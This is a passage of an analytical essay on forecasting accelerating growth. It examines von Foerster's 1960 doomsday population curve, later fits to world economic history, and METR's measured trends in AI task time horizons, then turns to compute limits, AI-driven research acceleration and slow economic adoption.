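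Even a forecaster who assumes a power law needs very precise data. With growth starting at 10 per cent a year, an estimate of r = 1.1 puts the blow-up a century away. If that estimate could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the blow-up could come as soon as 50 years from now or never. Real measurements of AI capability and research effort are at least that noisy. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. A record of past generation times would have the same weakness as any other finite record. But engineers can also investigate what limits the speed of a training run or an experiment, and so estimate in advance how short a cycle could become.

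## Extending the growth curve of world history

The longest record that anyone has extrapolated to a singularity is that of human population and economic output over thousands of years. Some writers take this record as evidence that AI could set off another great acceleration in growth. The date predicted by one well-known extrapolation has now passed, so we can examine how a curve that fitted two thousand years of history failed within a lifetime.

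### Infinity on 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in Science called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. A hyperbola fitted these with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

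Here N is the number of people, t is the year, and the bracketed term is the time left before N becomes infinite. The fitted date has a margin of 5.5 years on either side. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained, so the formula gives a population of 2.8 billion; the actual figure was 3.0 billion. At the start of 2020, 6.87 years remained, and the formula gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the actual figure. A month before the date, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion.

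| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Late 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For about thirty years, the forecast was too low. Umpleby's 1987 article in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

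Population growth fell behind the formula before total population did. The formula required population to grow by about 2.4 per cent a year in the mid-1980s, but the actual rate in that decade was 1.8 per cent. Because population had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s and 1970s, the total still looked in line with the formula long after growth had stopped accelerating.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, since animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster's team suggested that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against hunger and disease, so its growth rate rises with its size. The fitted exponent implied that the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to population size.

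This feedback requires more people to produce better technology, and better technology to produce more surviving children. The second link broke as people became richer, fewer of their children died, and they chose to have smaller families. Open Philanthropy puts the peak of world population growth at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and says the rate has halved since. The first link may be intact, but the feedback can't continue without the second.

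The margin of 5.5 years runs until the spring of 2032, so the forecast has not quite expired, but nobody expects it to come true. The margin covered only the uncertainty in estimating the date from the data, assuming the formula continued to hold. It did not include the chance that the formula would stop holding, which was by far the bigger risk.

Von Foerster probably understood this. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself. Von Foerster's paper ended by calling for families of just over two children. It also ran the curve backwards, which put the first human 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

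### More people, more ideas

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. He began with output

Y = Ap^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because the supply of land is fixed. Income per person is then Ap^(α − 1), which falls as people crowd onto the land. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population rises whenever income is above some subsistence level ȳ and shrinks whenever it is below. Income therefore stays at ȳ, and population settles at

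p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people, all as poor as before.

The second assumption concerns ideas. A plough design costs the same to invent whether a thousand people use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology then grows at the rate gp, where g is the research productivity of one person. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

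(1/p) dp/dt = gp/(1 − α)

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population size. This is the standard growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 2 and A as population.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. If growth had followed his estimated relationship from 1960, when there were 3 billion people, the population would have become infinite in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

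A better test compares regions that lost contact with one another, because it doesn't depend on one rising curve. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If all these regions began with similar technology and equally low population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and their technology should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas.

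| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

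This is suggestive evidence that more people produce more ideas, but it covers only five cases. A larger landmass also offers more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking without any effect of population. The model fits the ranking better than it fits the actual densities. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density, and it matches the Old World only if the feedback is about six times as strong as in Kremer's worldwide data. He lists several possible reasons, including poor estimates and differences in land quality.

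Kremer also offered an explanation for the recent slowdown in population growth. Populations take time to grow, so when technology improves fast enough, income rises above subsistence before the population catches up. If people who are already fairly well off have fewer children as they get richer, population growth eventually falls. Kremer wrote this more than twenty years after growth had peaked, so he was not predicting the slowdown, but the same mechanism accounts for both the acceleration and its end.

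### Later curves and later dates

Once population no longer followed the curve, researchers turned to other quantities and more elaborate equations. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used population figures from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output, and share prices. They modified the basic curve by adding cycles that get shorter as the singularity approaches. They refitted the population data after removing points from either end or adding one. Leaving out one version that stopped at 1970, these fits gave a date of 2052, plus or minus ten years. The curve without cycles gave 2078, and the second-best fit with cycles gave 2079, both outside that margin.

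They took the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition, because friction and finite size smooth out every singularity in the real world. This interpretation is coherent, but it makes the claim hard to test, since both faster and slower growth then count as support. Their forecast for the Dow Jones index of American shares is easier to check. They extended a fit to 210 years of prices and expected the index to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned readers to be very sceptical of the extrapolation. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and ended 2025 below 50,000.

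Robin Hanson doubted that world output had followed a single growth curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) divided two million years of output into periods of steady exponential growth. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial economy is gradually approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. This version had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

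Each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson estimated that if another jump were as large as an earlier one, output would double every one to three weeks. An alternative model with four modes gave doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the final version, Hanson concluded only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. The evidence is weak because the sample consists of two or three earlier jumps.

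His preferred model also implied that the industrial mode would overtake the farming mode in 2020, when total growth should be the average of the two rates, about 5.5 per cent a year. According to Open Philanthropy, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year, so the predicted speed-up had not come.

David Roodman's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy was the most careful attempt to fit a single curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His equation lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger, and adds random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, whose effects carry forward. He then simulated 10,000 histories. Starting from 10,000 BC, half had exploded by 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of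 no explosion ever was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The figure implies too much certainty because, like von Foerster's margin, it assumes that the equation holds, and Roodman's own checks gave reasons to doubt that. He refitted the model using only the data before a given date and compared the next actual figure with the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulated paths, while the four figures since 1990 were all low. Independent random shocks would rarely produce such runs, so he concluded that the model was not flexible enough for an event as large as the industrial revolution. In a version with natural resources that the economy could use up, output exploded and then collapsed.

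| Fit | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population, 24 estimates to 1958 | Hyperbola | Infinite in 2026.9 ± 5.5 years |
| Hanson, 2000 | World output since 2 million BC, 54 points | Hyperbola, for comparison | Infinite in 2004; no range given |
| Hanson, 2000 | The same | Three exponential modes | Never infinite; perhaps a faster mode within a century |
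| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population to 1998, output, share prices | Power law with shortening cycles | Singular in 2052 ± 10 years |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | Accelerating growth with random shocks | Infinite in 2047 ± 16 years |

The last two dates agree well, but they are not independent. Both depend on ancient population figures from a small group of sources, and both fits include the recent slowdown, which pushes both dates later.

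### What the ancient figures are worth

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so figures for that time are estimates. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seemed to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined newer archaeological data, which did not clearly show accelerating growth, and concluded that people know little about how fast premodern economies grew.

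The uncertainty in early population estimates is large enough to reverse the trend. Kremer's main source puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth rises from 0.037 per cent in the first period to 0.061 per cent in the second. But Kremer also reprints estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose ranges have midpoints of 300 million for the year 1 and 510 million for 1500. With those midpoints and the same starting population, annual growth slows from 0.043 to 0.035 per cent. Von Foerster's formula gives only 95 million for the year 1.

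Ancient output figures add very little to this. Hanson used a series from the economic historian DeLong (1998), as did Johansen and Sornette for world output. DeLong combined population estimates with estimates of income per person, but the income figures he drew on begin in 1820. Hanson explains that DeLong inferred earlier incomes from the rate of population growth. Roodman's first data point is 4 million people multiplied by 400 dollars a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. Population and output therefore follow the same curve before 1800 largely because scholars built the output series from the population series.

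Kremer makes a fair point that random errors in the data should hide a link between population and growth rather than create one. He also found the link in three other sets of estimates. These points don't cover errors that run in one direction, which could arise if the people who made the estimates already had a theory about how populations grow. Kremer considered that possibility and thought any such theory would have worked against his own theory.

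### One long acceleration or a few separate ones

Garfinkel proposes instead that the growth rate rose once, over the centuries around the industrial revolution, with no long-standing hyperbolic trend leading up to it. He judged this view at least as consistent with the evidence as the hyperbolic one. If he is right, the acceleration might be over.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in a comment on Garfinkel's review that the figures for the year 1 were too noisy to use. He still thought the case for continuous acceleration was stronger than Garfinkel supposed. He argued that a model with separate regimes should fit better even if it is false, because it has more parameters, yet it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best. Kremer's table supports the claim about the fit after 1500. Population grew by about 0.25 per cent a year in the sixteenth century, 0.33 per cent in the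 early eighteenth, 0.58 per cent in the early nineteenth and 1.8 per cent in the 1950s, with no single jump. But a one-off transition that took four centuries would look much the same, so the data after 1500 can't distinguish between the two models.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is strictly proportional to the size of the economy, which is Kremer's r = 2, whereas any r above 1 leads to infinity. Roodman's own estimate was equivalent to about 1.55. Evidence against strict proportionality is therefore not evidence against acceleration. He also complained that almost nobody in this literature specifies how large or persistent the random errors should be, which leaves it unclear what it means for one curve to fit better than another. But he was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and he admitted that with data this bad, sophisticated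 statistics may be no better than careful verbal argument.

The strongest evidence against extending the curve is recent. On a smooth hyperbola with Roodman's exponent and date, the world economy should have been growing by more than 6 per cent a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. By 2037 output would have to be nearly seven times its 2019 level. Modern figures are far more reliable than anything from antiquity, and they have been below the curve for decades. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that this one may be only a pause. He may be right, but a forecaster who treats every slowdown as a pause has no way to recognise that the trend has ended.

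Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that even if growth came in separate episodes, with industry as a new mode of growth, there might be another, faster mode. The two views differ more on timing. Continuous acceleration implies that growth should already be speeding up again, whereas a new mode could begin after a long period of steady growth that gave no hint of it.

### Workers that can be copied

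In Kremer's model, better technology raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke because rich societies no longer use extra output to raise more children. AI might restore it, because those societies could spend the extra output on computers. If AI systems running on those computers could do the work of inventors, more output would again lead to more ideas. Copying a trained system also takes far less time than raising and educating a person, so the new loop could run much faster than the old one.

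Tom Davidson develops this argument in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. He finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30 per cent a year, once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a knife edge, because they require the returns to accumulating machines and AI to exceed the critical value, r = 1.

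That is a good reason not to trust a model that merely assumes returns above the critical value. But the objection is weaker than it sounds, because only steady exponential growth needs returns of exactly that value. The important question is whether returns in the real economy would be above or below it, and history offers some evidence. If Kremer is right, returns were above the critical value for most of the past, when the number of workers could grow along with output. But those were the returns to human inventors working on the problems of their own time, and the evidence comes from the same doubtful figures.

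So the reply leaves open the possibility of another acceleration but doesn't support any of the dates. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible route to a future explosion, but his model doesn't include AI, and his 2047 date doesn't depend on how good AI systems are. If AI did restore the feedback, the timing would depend on when machines became able to replace inventors, and data on medieval populations are no help in predicting that.

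### One decade on a curve of millennia

In 1960, von Foerster's team had to extend their data by only 4 per cent in years, but that extension contained almost all of the population doublings on their curve. They thought the extrapolation was modest, and calculated that Charlemagne, with the formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. On their curve, however, the population had doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

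Curves fitted to long records are also insensitive to short periods. Hanson's fits left unexplained swings that lasted roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so a decade or even a century of unusual growth barely affects them. When Kremer weighted each period by its length in a statistical test, he found little evidence of a break in 1970, even though the greatest change in the history of human fertility was under way. A method that can miss such a change after twenty years can't be expected to predict the next one.

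The long record gives us reason not to treat modern growth as a law of nature. Growth of 3 per cent a year would have seemed fantastic to anyone before 1700, and growth has certainly risen over the last few centuries, whatever happened in antiquity. Davidson uses this to argue that people who distrust every detailed model should still give some probability to explosive growth. That seems right, but the record doesn't settle how large the probability should be, because that depends on how one counts. There have been two great accelerations, to farming and to industry, in about 12,000 years, or one every 600 decades, which would make another in the 2030s very unlikely. Hanson counts in doublings of world output instead. By his figures, hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, while industry had already lasted for more than 9.2 by 2000 and the world economy has doubled again since,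 so by this count another acceleration is overdue.

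## Extending measured trends in AI capability

Records of AI progress cover only a few years, but they measure AI directly and are far more precise than estimates of ancient populations. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Extrapolating the growth in time horizons is simple, and almost all the difficulty is in determining what they measure and why they keep rising.

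### How METR measures a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for a set of 228 tasks. Most are software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each answer. METR recruited software engineers and timed their attempts, usually about four per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

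METR then runs an AI system on the tasks several times without human help and fits a curve:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. The constant a measures the system's ability, and b measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, is 2^(a/b).

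Suppose a system completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, odds of 4 to 1, and each doubling of task length halves the odds. The odds are then 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and even on four-hour tasks, so the system's time horizon is four hours. It still completes a third of eight-hour tasks. The calculation doesn't include how long the AI itself takes, so a four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the system works for four hours.

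### A trend measured on changing tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) based the original seven-month doubling time on 170 tasks. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and explained the effects in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

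The estimated trend changed when the tasks changed. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. Estimates for the same models also changed, falling by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55 per cent for GPT-5. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

By then METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure for public models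 comes from new tasks with checkable answers.

Comparing figures across these task sets can mislead badly. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but measuring from 12 hours in February 2026 to the same 27 hours implies a doubling every eight months. The difference probably reflects the harder tasks and the wide interval around the February figure more than any slowdown in AI progress.

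The doubling time is nevertheless more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings to allow for failed attempts, small samples and guessed values. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one engineer and another would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon doubles, but the ratio between this year's and last year's stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

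An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. For example, METR might have given harder tasks to better engineers, whose faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the straight line that has fitted reasonably well so far. If difficulty rises slowly between 30 and 300 hours, a modest improvement could take AI from 30-hour tasks to 300-hour tasks. If it rises steeply, time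 horizons could almost stop growing even while AI systems kept improving.

### Two years ahead

If the trend continues for two years at 3.6 months per doubling, 6.7 doublings would multiply 27 hours by about 100. At seven months per doubling, the multiplier would be only about 11.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 49 hours | 89 hours | 290 hours |
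| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 86 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024, older tasks) | 110 hours | 460 hours | 8,000 hours |

Full-time work is about 170 hours a month, so the two-year forecasts range from less than two months of work to nearly four years. METR measured all three doubling times, and a forecaster can make a case for each. The longest record gives the slowest growth, and the most recent data may reflect conditions that won't last. The six-month forecasts differ by a factor of 2.3, while the interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. Another half year of data might therefore not show clearly which rate is right.

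Testing the longer forecasts would take a lot of engineers' time. Four attempts at a 2,700-hour task would take more than five person-years, and a single attempt would take 16 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold during that one attempt. Nguyen and Fithian think that METR's method would be hard to extend past tasks of about 30 hours, the longest in the data they studied. For longer tasks, METR would have to rely increasingly on estimates of how long people would take, which are easier to get wrong than measured times.

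### Why a ceiling is invisible early

The table assumes that nothing limits growth. The logistic equation, which adds a ceiling K, is

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

where A is the level reached so far. The percentage growth rate is r(1 − A/K). If the ceiling is 100 times the present level, growth today is 0.99r, and if it is 10,000 times the present level, growth is 0.9999r. At METR's latest rate, the lower ceiling makes the doubling time about one day longer than the higher one does. METR's 95 per cent interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days, so no such difference could show up in the data.

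The two ceilings nevertheless lead to very different results. If the time horizon starts at 27 hours and r is set to a doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches 250 hours after one year under the lower ceiling and 270 under the higher one. After two years it reaches about 1,400 and 2,700 hours, and after three, 2,500 and 25,000. When A reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by 10 per cent, which might just be detectable, and the steepest point of the curve is less than a year away.

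To find out about a ceiling, a forecaster therefore has to look for its cause. Ge and colleagues analyze technologies that multiply one another's effects, where each follows its own S-curve and the steepest points fall at evenly spaced dates. They prove that the combined effect grows exponentially until the first technology passes its steepest point. Growth then slows as each of the others does the same, and stops after the last. If two technologies each double in effect every year, their combined effect quadruples every year, but once one of them levels off, the combined effect only doubles. Engineers may have some idea whether a new technology is coming to replace one that levels off.

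The shape of a fitted curve also depends on how the forecaster measures errors. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve by minimising squared errors in the time horizon itself. On that scale, missing a three-hour time horizon by an hour counts 900 times as much as missing a four-minute one by two minutes, so the few newest models largely determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the two-minute miss the larger error if both predictions are too low. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give opposite impressions of whether growth is slowing.

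### How the choice of measure changes the trend

Ord warned that a time horizon could become infinite merely because reliability reached 100 per cent. Well before that point, small gains in reliability produce very large gains in the time horizon. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI system fails at a constant rate per hour of human working time. It then completes 97.5 per cent of one-hour tasks if its time horizon is 27 hours, 99.7 per cent if it is 270 hours, and 99.97 per cent if it is 2,700 hours. The hundredfold increase in the two-year forecast therefore corresponds to a rise of less than three percentage points in the success rate on one-hour tasks.

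Both descriptions are correct. A failure rate that is tolerable in one-hour jobs would ruin most year-long projects, so those last percentage points matter a lot. But Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might do much harder work with less computing power.

A test with a fixed maximum score cannot measure further progress once AI models reach that maximum, which can happen within months. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one.

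Nobody could have extrapolated the November result from the March one, because a score near zero gives no growth rate. Even in hindsight, the progress looks different depending on the measure. The standard score rose by about 70 percentage points and can rise by at most 30 more. The odds of success implied by that score rose more than 230-fold, doubling about once a month, and would be infinite at 100 per cent. The adapted setup reached 100 per cent in November 2026, which is a singularity by this measure, but the only consequence was that the test could no longer detect improvement.

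The 30-point difference between the two setups also means that the score measures a model together with its surrounding software. OpenAI had already raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings so that the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. The adapted setup may be more relevant for forecasting what AI can do in practice, since users also adapt their software, but the standard setup is fairer for comparing models. A trend line that switched from one setup to the other would show a jump caused by the switch, not by better models.

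Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does, and that without one nobody can establish whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". He is right about capability in general, but a forecaster can avoid much of the problem by predicting something specific, such as the date when an AI system will complete half of all month-long software tasks of a certain kind. That forecast can be checked without such a scale, though the forecaster still has to show that the tasks matter.

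### How much AI speeds up its own development

All these extrapolations assume that AI does not affect the growth rate. The rate could rise if AI does a growing share of AI research. Two companies have released evidence on whether this has begun.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

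Applying METR's formula to these four percentages, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a time horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but the October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Real research tasks probably have more missing context and fewer clear criteria for success than test tasks. The calculation is rough, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

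The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

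METR's November tests found a similar weakness. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capability.

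This pattern is partly due to how models are trained. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. Choosing a research direction is one example, since it can take months to find out whether the choice was wise. A trend measured on checkable tasks may therefore continue for years without carrying over to the rest of research.

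The best outside evidence on the overall speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which compared the company's recent progress with its earlier pace. The Rundown AI gives the central result as 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, the comparison was not a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check the explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

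One partial check is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. If Claude had done that share instantly and the rest had gone at the old pace, the work would have gone 1.35 times as fast. A near-doubling would therefore also require substantial help with the tasks people still led, or some other cause, such as more computing power.

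Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), stresses another of METR's findings, that no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns had appeared that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason for concern, but bottlenecks that barely matter at twice the old speed can become the main limit at ten times. If agents did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go five times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly, including much of what they are now worst at. How far research could speed up also depends on the generation time, which is the time each system needs to finish building its successor.

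### Inputs that may not keep pace

The trend in time horizons also depends on a rapidly growing supply of computing power. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They thought this growth could probably continue until 2030, with electric power and chip production as the tightest limits.

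A crude calculation shows how much a shortfall in computing could matter. Fourfold annual growth in computing means two doublings a year. At METR's latest rate, time horizons double 3.3 times a year, or about 1.7 times for each doubling of computing. If that ratio held and computing doubled only once a year, time horizons would double about every seven months, as they did between 2019 and 2025. This calculation overstates the slowdown if algorithms would keep improving anyway, and understates it if researchers need computing power to improve them.

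Capital spending by the largest technology companies is growing more slowly than fourfold a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion that year, and Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. At that growth rate, their spending would reach $2.4 trillion in 2028, or roughly 8 per cent of current US output. Cheaper computing and devoting a larger share of it to the biggest training runs would make up some of the difference, but that share can't rise indefinitely.

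Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, which is growth of about 15 per cent a year. Faster construction could push use above this projection, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

Developers may also run short of training text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for such text on problems with checkable answers, because a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the results. It helps less with knowledge that people seldom write down.

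Reinforcement learning may also have given the trend a temporary boost. When a method uses only a small share of a developer's computing, the developer can expand its use much faster than total computing grows. Raising the share from 2 to 50 per cent, for example, gives the method 25 times as much computing, on top of any growth in the total. The developer cannot repeat such an increase, because a share of 50 per cent can at most double. If such a shift explains much of the growth in time horizons since 2024, they could go back to doubling more slowly even if spending on computing continued to rise as planned.

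## From AI capability to changes in the economy and society

A forecaster could know exactly what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and still be badly wrong about the economy that year, because firms have to adopt the systems and reorganise around them, laws have to allow their use, and some work may go no faster however capable the systems are. Economists' estimates of how far such slow work could hold back growth depend heavily on whether any essential tasks will remain that only people can do.

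### Between a working system and higher output

Many people use AI occasionally, but few depend on it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent used it daily. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though in computing and publishing the share was above 60 per cent. Adopting AI doesn't always affect profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent.

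Reorganisation can take much longer than adoption. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories gained from electricity. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts saved little. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

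AI also requires investment in things like usable data, new procedures and trained staff. Statisticians count little of this spending as investment, which is one reason Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson expect measured productivity to look poor at first and improve later. Legal requirements can cause further delay. If a doctor must check every diagnosis, a system that diagnoses in a second can save only part of the doctor's time.

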